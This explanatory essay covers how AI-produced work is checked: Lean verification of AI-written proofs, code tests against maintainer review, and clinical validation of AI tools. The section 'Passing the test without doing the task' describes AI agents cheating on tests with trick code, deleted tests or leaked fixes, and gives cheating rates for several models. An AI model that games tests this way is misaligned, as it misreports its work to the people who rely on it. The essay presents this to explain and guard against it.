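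Finally, checking whether the proof is valid depends on the kernel being correct. Testers can guard against bugs in the kernel by running the proof through other kernels written by different people.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers, written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. It withdrew three the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument, as well as a construction used in two follow-up papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

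Nobody could have checked most of the 722 papers in a day, so the three withdrawals do not establish an error rate of 0.4%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warned that some results without a formal proof might be wrong, and that it called the papers "raw research data". Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first. That would have made it harder for readers to confuse them with the papers that had no formal proof.

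About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The share that Lean confirmed is smaller, though many readers would assume the two are the same. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and seems to have published whatever formal proofs were ready.

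As of mid-November, nobody had systematically asked the four questions about the whole release, though the post's author saw no reason to expect failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Sutherland worried most about the papers without formal proofs.

Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model had failed to solve. The number of failures hardly matters for a properly checked proof, but it matters for the other papers, because some mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed in thousands of attempts.

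### A checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

Even a complete formal proof may be poor evidence for the written proof published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The company released a 166-page paper and a formal proof in Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they differ.

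In one place, the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. These differences don't cast doubt on the final theorem, which Lean has checked. But a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's intermediate results can't assume that Lean has checked it. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's versions are wrong.

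They use a much simpler example to show how a wrong argument can be paired with a valid proof. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to turn that argument into Lean. The factoring is wrong, because when *x* is 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that Lean accepted it might have thought the original argument was sound.

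Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. That limit applies to translating all possible texts, so it's still possible to compare one paper with its code. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. Their advice that written proofs still need ordinary peer review is sound even without the theoretical result.

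### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. He conjectured that this function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers whose real part is ½.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, over about six weeks. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page statement, with no version that a person could read. In a footnote, Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and warned that the statement's account of them "might make zero sense". In any earlier decade, that admission would probably have ended the discussion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* expected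 the checking to take weeks, but it took about a day.

It went so quickly partly because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement, only a few lines long, requires every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero to have real part ½, except those of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*. The "+ 1" is there because *n* can be zero, the same detail that spoils the Fermat example. The statement also excludes *s* = 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics, because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Since this wording came from Mathlib, neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof.

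Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public log of the checks. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the proof used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also exported the proof to a single 62-gigabyte file that other programs could check. By late evening on the first day, the log recorded these results:

| Checker | Result |
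|---|---|
| nanoda, an independent kernel written in the Rust language | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, another independent kernel | Accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes |
| lean4lean, a version of the kernel written in Lean | Accepted every file, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
| Lean's official kernel | Accepted every file; a separate run on the exported proof was unfinished |
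| Older versions of con-leche and con-ron | Gave no verdict, because they could not process one kind of definition |

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by answering Xena's four questions. The statement of the hypothesis was Mathlib's own. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several kernels had accepted the proof, including con-leche and con-ron, which have been formally proved never to accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. The testers also ran these checks on the exported file, which contains no code that could interfere with them.

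By 22 November, someone had also rebuilt the whole project on a machine with no network connection and got an identical file, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) describes a version that one team compressed to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the proof's original length.

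These programs need about 100 gigabytes of memory, so most people will never run them. But the people who did worked separately and used different programs, and anyone who doubts them can download the same file. Alpöge's claim was extremely bold, but it was not hype, because the evidence was on the same website.

(A smaller claim fared worse. News reports repeated a remark by Alpöge that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later apologised for the figure, which was a joke, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).)

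### The disproof that Lean accepted

Four months earlier, Lean had accepted a false proof concerning the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It had no missing steps, and both Lean's official kernel and a slightly outdated copy of nanoda accepted it. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel, which failed to make a required check on a certain kind of definition. Anyone exploiting the bug could prove a contradiction, and from that any statement.

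Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported the bug on 28 July. De Moura writes that the Lean team had a fix ready within an hour, and Lean's release notes show that a corrected version came out the same day.

Nanoda did not have this bug, but the outdated copy had an unrelated one, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Both checkers accepted the false proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

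De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work, since it took two separate bugs to fool two programs, but that people must keep them up to date. Paulson (2026), who works on a rival proof assistant called Isabelle, is less impressed with them in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel, with complicated kinds of definition built outside it from a few basic principles, so that mistakes in those definitions could not make a false theorem pass.

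De Moura's account, published two days after Paulson's, partly answers the objection. An OpenAI researcher had used a cybersecurity AI to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not a published theorem, but they show that a second kernel can catch what the first one misses. Paulson's preference for a smaller kernel is still reasonable, because code outside the kernel can't break it.

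Lean4lean would not have caught the bug, because its developer had copied that part of the official kernel's design, including the bug. The project aims to prove mathematically that the kernel is correct, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed another bug. But the proof did not yet cover the part that failed in July.

Kernel bugs are a greater threat now that AI writes proofs too. Two unrelated bugs would rarely coincide by accident, but a capable model searching for anything that passes may find the one place where they do. Models can also help developers find bugs. A week before the Collatz fix, the Lean team repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's notes for that release.

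Testers checked the Riemann proof much more rigorously than the Collatz disproof. By November the developers had fixed the known bugs, and the testers used more checkers, including two that had themselves been proved correct. A false proof would have had to pass all of them. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet.

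### Understanding, importance and originality

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results in number theory, and some in computing, by assuming a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves that broader version for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Any result that depended only on that version is now established, even if nobody can explain why the hypothesis holds.

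Many mathematicians, though, value a proof mainly for its explanation. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all" (Quanta Magazine, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it (The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). Mathematicians had the same complaint about the Navier–Stokes paper. They believed it was correct, but one told NPR that it "doesn't teach us much" as written (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

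Mathematicians may come to understand an AI-written proof later. OpenAI's October release included a 49-page paper on a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Radziwiłł said the paper's argument could fit into half a page, as Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports. At least some of the difficulty of reading these proofs therefore comes from how AI writes them, not from the mathematics.

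A formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted has to be useful for something other than confirming it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem impressive but think its 13 million lines probably have little lasting value, since mathematicians had long accepted the theorem. They also describe a team that was carefully formalising a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company produced an AI-written version. The team found it easier to discard the company's code and do the work properly, with AI's help, than to clean it up.

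Passing the kernel also doesn't make a theorem important. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's October papers in number theory and found only seven relevant. The number of verified theorems is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has contributed to mathematics, and a company could inflate that number by having the model prove thousands of minor variations.

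The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, requires more than a computer check. The proof must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute had not yet decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. It would accept a proof copied from a textbook, and it would have accepted formal versions of the published Erdős solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem themselves, and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. The Lean code can't settle the dispute, because the same proof would pass regardless of who had the idea first.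 Evidence of who had it first would have to come from dated drafts and records of who had access to them.

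## Software: tests, review and proofs about code

A Lean proof covers every case of a theorem, but programmers usually check code by running it on chosen examples and comparing the results with the answers they expect. A collection of these examples is called a test suite.

### What a test suite misses

Suppose the café owner's lease requires at least thirty days' notice before its end date. She asks an AI tool for a Python function that tells her whether she is giving notice early enough:

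```
from datetime import date

def enough_notice(given, end):
    return end.month - given.month >= 1

assert enough_notice(date(2027, 3, 1), date(2027, 6, 30)) == True
assert enough_notice(date(2027, 6, 20), date(2027, 6, 30)) == False
```

The last two lines test that, for a lease ending on 30 June, notice on 1 March is early enough and notice on 20 June is too late. The function passes both tests, but it only subtracts one month's number from the other. It would accept one day's notice, given on 31 May for a lease ending on 1 June. It would also reject 91 days' notice, given on 1 November for a lease ending on 31 January, because 1 − 11 is less than 1.

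More tests might not help. If the lease ends on 30 June 2027, the function is right for every day from 1 January onwards, so a tester could try all 181 days and find nothing wrong. To find the error, the tester would have to vary the end date too.

Ordinary tests are also weak evidence of security, because they use inputs a normal user might enter, while an attacker looks for inputs nobody thought of. In slides for a March 2026 talk, de Moura cites a finding by the security company Veracode that 45% of the code generated by more than 100 AI models failed basic security tests. Those models are older than today's. Passing tests also doesn't show that other programmers can maintain the code. A program that repeats the thirty-day rule in twelve places may pass every test, but anyone who changes the rule has to find all twelve.

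### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers of open-source projects review proposed changes and decide which ones to merge. Their decisions are a stricter standard than tests, and METR has compared the two using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 Python projects. Each problem is a real issue that a programmer has since resolved. The AI model gets a description of the issue and the old code, and it passes if its change satisfies the tests for that issue without breaking anything that worked before.

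In 2025, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 larger tasks. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without being told who wrote them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

That estimate allows for disagreement among maintainers. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. On that scale, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower in maintainers' reviews than on tests.

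Some of the rejected changes were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the original problem, so the tests had passed code that didn't work.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured AI in the comparison. Having to tidy up code that already passes its tests may help explain why AI slowed down the experienced developers in METR's earlier trial.

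### When the tests are at fault

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

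The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a later audit, explains that programmers write such tests to check one specific change, not every valid solution.

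About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. When OpenAI prompted models from three companies, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Their training data had evidently included those problems.

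Tests that reject correct code make a model's score too low, while memorized answers make it too high. The score alone does not show how far these errors cancel out.

The maintainers in METR's study reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they would have accepted a failed change for only one of those problems. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on problems that a model often failed. The maintainers could also reject working code for its style.

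### A stricter standard

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. For its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They wrote grading criteria for correctness, design and thoroughness. For example, if a prompt describes a bug that also exists in a similar part of the program, a thorough solution fixes it in both places. Some criteria are "blocking", and a solution that fails to meet them scores zero.

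The new version has harder tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Each model's score fell, but some fell much further than others:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

SWE-2 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by less than five points on the older version and by more than 21 on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

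These scores don't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge. More than 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions may have met the blocking criteria, because a solution that meets them can still lose marks on other criteria. The developers also wrote the criteria in advance, so the score only estimates what a maintainer would decide.

Maintainers also miss problems. Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged in 80% of the tasks, and its audits often found subtle faults in the merged versions, including a security vulnerability that Cognition reported to the project.

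### Passing the test without doing the task

An AI agent that can read the two tests for the notice function could pass both with this line:

```
return given.month == 3
```

The code gives the expected answers for the March and June dates without checking when the lease ends. An agent that developers reward only for passing tests may learn such tricks, much as the lease summariser might learn to invent notice periods. This is most likely on hard tasks, where a trick may be easier to find than a real solution.

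An agent that can edit files might delete a failing test or change the answer the test expects. An agent that can search the web or the project's history might find the published fix. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information it would not have in the real setting the evaluation imitates. A pass gained by cheating would look like any other. NIST searched transcripts of the agents' work for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported.

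How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In early December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security startup Gray Swan reported cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A developer can make cheating harder by hiding some tests and preventing the agent from editing the rest. If the café owner's developer had a hidden test in which notice is given in April, the line above would fail it.

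### Translating Bun in eleven days

Strong tests can justify relying on far more code than anyone could read closely. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is not neutral.

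Bun's existing test suite ran 60,624 tests on Linux, making nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. They predated the translation, so Claude had not written them to suit its own code. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and confirmed by hand that they were running.

The translation also had to pass other checks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun for years. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change with instructions to find faults. They caught one piece of code that the compiler had accepted but that would have freed the same memory twice. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same faults, but the compiler and the tests work quite differently.

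Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, but did not yet consider it ready for a stable release. By 8 July, the team knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and had fixed them all. One arose because Claude had translated Zig's `assert` into Rust's similar-looking `debug_assert!`. Code inside Zig's `assert` always runs, while code inside `debug_assert!` runs during debugging but is left out of the version that users get. The missing code included a step that Bun needed for updating web pages during development.

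The suite of 60,000 tests missed another fault. Bun keeps a list of long filenames, and Claude had left a temporary number in the code that set the list's size. This cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed, but evidently no test had used a project that big.

The team also added fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and looks for crashes. The team ran the parts of Bun that read code and data files 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. That is few for so many runs, but fuzzing is better at finding crashes than wrong answers.

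Prisma, an outside company that hosts applications on Bun, had found that the old version's memory use could keep growing until the system shut it down. In the same test, the Rust version's memory use stayed flat. The Rust version also recovered from a database failure that had regularly stopped the old one. Prisma launched a public beta on it, but warned that people still needed to review the translated code. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) had counted 13,365 places marked "unsafe", where the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for preventing some memory errors.

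The first stable release came on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (2026), more than three months after Sumner merged the code. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complained that the team had repeatedly missed its announced dates and had more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting. "Eleven days" therefore covers only the time needed to get the translation through its tests, and is misleading as the time to a finished product.

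Other companies may not be able to repeat this. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, from the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, argues that such a project needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well. A company with 200 tests for the same amount of code could pass them all and still know little about whether its translation worked.

### Proving a program correct

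A proof can cover inputs that no test suite could get through. A file of just 100 bytes can have more than 10²⁴⁰ different contents, so nobody could test a compression program on all of them. De Moura's slides describe how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in the language C, into Lean. The converted program passed its test suite, and the AI then proved a theorem about it. In simplified notation, the theorem is:

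decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

Here, *data* is any byte sequence smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), and *level* is the compression setting. The equation means that compressing the data and then decompressing it returns the exact original. Lean's kernel checks this proof the same way it checks a proof about prime numbers.

The theorem does not cover files of a gibibyte or more, so one slide's claim that the proof holds "for every possible input" is slightly too strong. The theorem is also about the Lean version, so the C library that other software uses could still contain bugs.

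The theorem also leaves out some things that users would expect. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it, provided the decompressor did the same. It also doesn't establish that other zlib programs can open the compressed files, that the program is fast, or that it handles damaged files safely. Tests are useful for checking these properties, even after a proof.

A program's specification, the formal statement of what it should do, can be a simpler program. De Moura wrote a short, inefficient function that applies an operation to every item in a tree of data, then asked an AI for a more efficient version and a proof that the two always give the same results. The AI produced 70 lines of code and proof. A reader can learn what the efficient version computes by reading the short one.

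The specification for the notice function could require the end date to be at least thirty days after the notice date. Nobody could prove that the month-subtracting version meets this specification, because 31 May and 1 June are a counterexample. But if the lease counts from the day the landlord *receives* the notice, a function proved to meet the specification could still give the café owner the wrong answer. De Moura expects AI to draft specifications, but says confirming they match what someone meant "remains the human job".

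A Lean proof describes what a program does according to Lean's rules, but the computer runs a version translated by a compiler. A program with a valid proof can still fail if the compiler has a bug, the processor is faulty or the computer runs out of memory. Developers therefore have good reason to test the compiled program on the kinds of computer that will run it.

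## Medicine: trials and local validation

A doctor who gets a computer alert about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can't test it before relying on it the way a programmer can test code. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh says that people can be certain sepsis occurred only "after the fact", but patients need treatment early. In breast screening, further tests soon show whether a woman who is called back has cancer, but if screening wrongly clears a woman with cancer, nobody may find out for years.

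Acting on an output can also make it harder to tell whether the output was right. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked. Researchers usually define sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so an alert that prompts those orders can look correct even if the patient doesn't have sepsis.

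Doctors therefore have to rely on validation, the kind of evidence that reliabilists accept for opaque systems. Developers can test a system on patients whose records they did not use to build it, and a hospital can test it on its own patients. A randomised trial can show whether using the system changes patients' outcomes. The hospital can keep monitoring the system after adopting it.

### One test, three clinics

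Even a sound accuracy figure can mislead a doctor whose patients differ from those it was measured on. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease that it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease that it clears. The chance that a flagged patient is ill is the test's positive predictive value, which depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the disease is.

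Suppose three clinics each test 100,000 women for breast cancer. In every clinic, the test has a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%, the figures from a Swedish trial described below.

| Share of women with cancer | Flagged, with cancer | Flagged, without cancer | Chance that a flagged woman has cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 161 | 1,497 | 10% |
| 0.8% | 644 | 1,488 | 30% |
| 10% | 8,050 | 1,350 | 86% |

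In the middle row, the test flags 644 (80.5%) of the 800 women with cancer and 1,488 (1.5%) of the 99,200 without it, so 644 / (644 + 1,488), or 30%, of the women it flags have cancer. The calculation is the same as for a passed check, with the disease rate in place of the share of right outputs. A clear result is less reassuring when the disease is more common. About one in 2,500 of the women the test clears in the first clinic has cancer, compared with one in 46 in the third.

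A hospital can't just put its own disease rate into this formula, though, because sensitivity and specificity often change with the patients too. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested software from Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records systems, at three hospitals near Boston. Among the patients it flagged, 13.7% of those over 69 had sepsis, compared with 22.9% of those under 34. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, so alerts would have been much more reliable for them if the software had been equally accurate for both groups. But it raised false alarms for 32% of the older patients without sepsis and for only 0.8% of the younger ones.

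### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used patients' records to update their risk scores every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues reported that the model had an AUC of 0.63 when tested on nearly 40,000 stays at Michigan's own hospital. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for almost one patient in five. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

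Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could perform well partly by detecting treatment that doctors had already started. The Michigan team used a different definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients. The advertised figure was therefore a poor guide for a hospital that wanted early warnings.

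Michigan's result did not hold at every hospital either. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several medical conditions.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune using their own past patient records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so its claim held up this time. Anyone who still judges the new version by the 2021 study is underestimating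 it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases.

The 60% figure overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model caught. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, which means the model caught only about 42% of the total.

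False alarms remain common, and their number depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues first counted each hospital stay once, using the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who did not develop it, from the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then repeatedly checked whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, which is closer to a doctor's experience of responding to alerts. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. These hospitals had not tuned the model, and tuning might have improved both results.

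Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts because it reduces interruptions. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come just before sepsis began. A hospital should therefore test the silencing rule along with the model.

The Boston hospitals tested the model in "silent" mode, in which clinical staff did not see its scores. This is a good way to run a local test because the scores cannot influence treatment. But neither study measured whether the alerts helped patients survive.

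### What the MASAI trial found

Finding out whether an AI system helps patients usually takes a trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have studied AI in randomised trials.

The largest trial of AI in breast screening is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which took place at four sites in Sweden's national programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with Transpara marking suspicious areas.

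*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added two years of follow-up on interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
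|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened and required 44% fewer readings. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without it.

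Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so a drop would suggest that the extra detection was catching dangerous tumours in time. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse than standard screening on this measure, but it did not show that it was better.

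ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which credits The Lancet as its source, hypes the result by stating that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the same figure but notes that the reduction was not significant.

After two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard-screening group, although random assignment should have made the groups very similar. AI-supported screening probably found many of the extra cancers earlier than standard screening would have, but some might never have caused harm, and the women who had them may have been treated unnecessarily. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive ones that had not spread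 to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds will be a better test, because the standard group's total should catch up if AI only found cancers sooner.

### Which uses the trial justifies

The MASAI trial justifies using the tested version of Transpara to decide which mammograms need a second reading and to mark suspicious areas, in a screening programme like Sweden's. At least one moderately to highly experienced radiologist read each mammogram, and all the images came from one type of machine.

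Gommers points out that the trial does not justify removing the last radiologist. It has not shown that AI-supported screening prevents deaths. It also provides no evidence about other companies' products, women who already have symptoms, or a chatbot that a patient asks to interpret her scan.

Some other uses also have evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD in which one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone also met the study's standard for doing no worse than two radiologists. In a Korean study, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection by 14%. The review gives an average for these two studies and MASAI but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

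### Testing the person and the chatbot together

In MASAI, the radiologists and AI did well together, but an AI system that performs well alone will not necessarily perform well with people. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested chatbots with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the right answers in advance.

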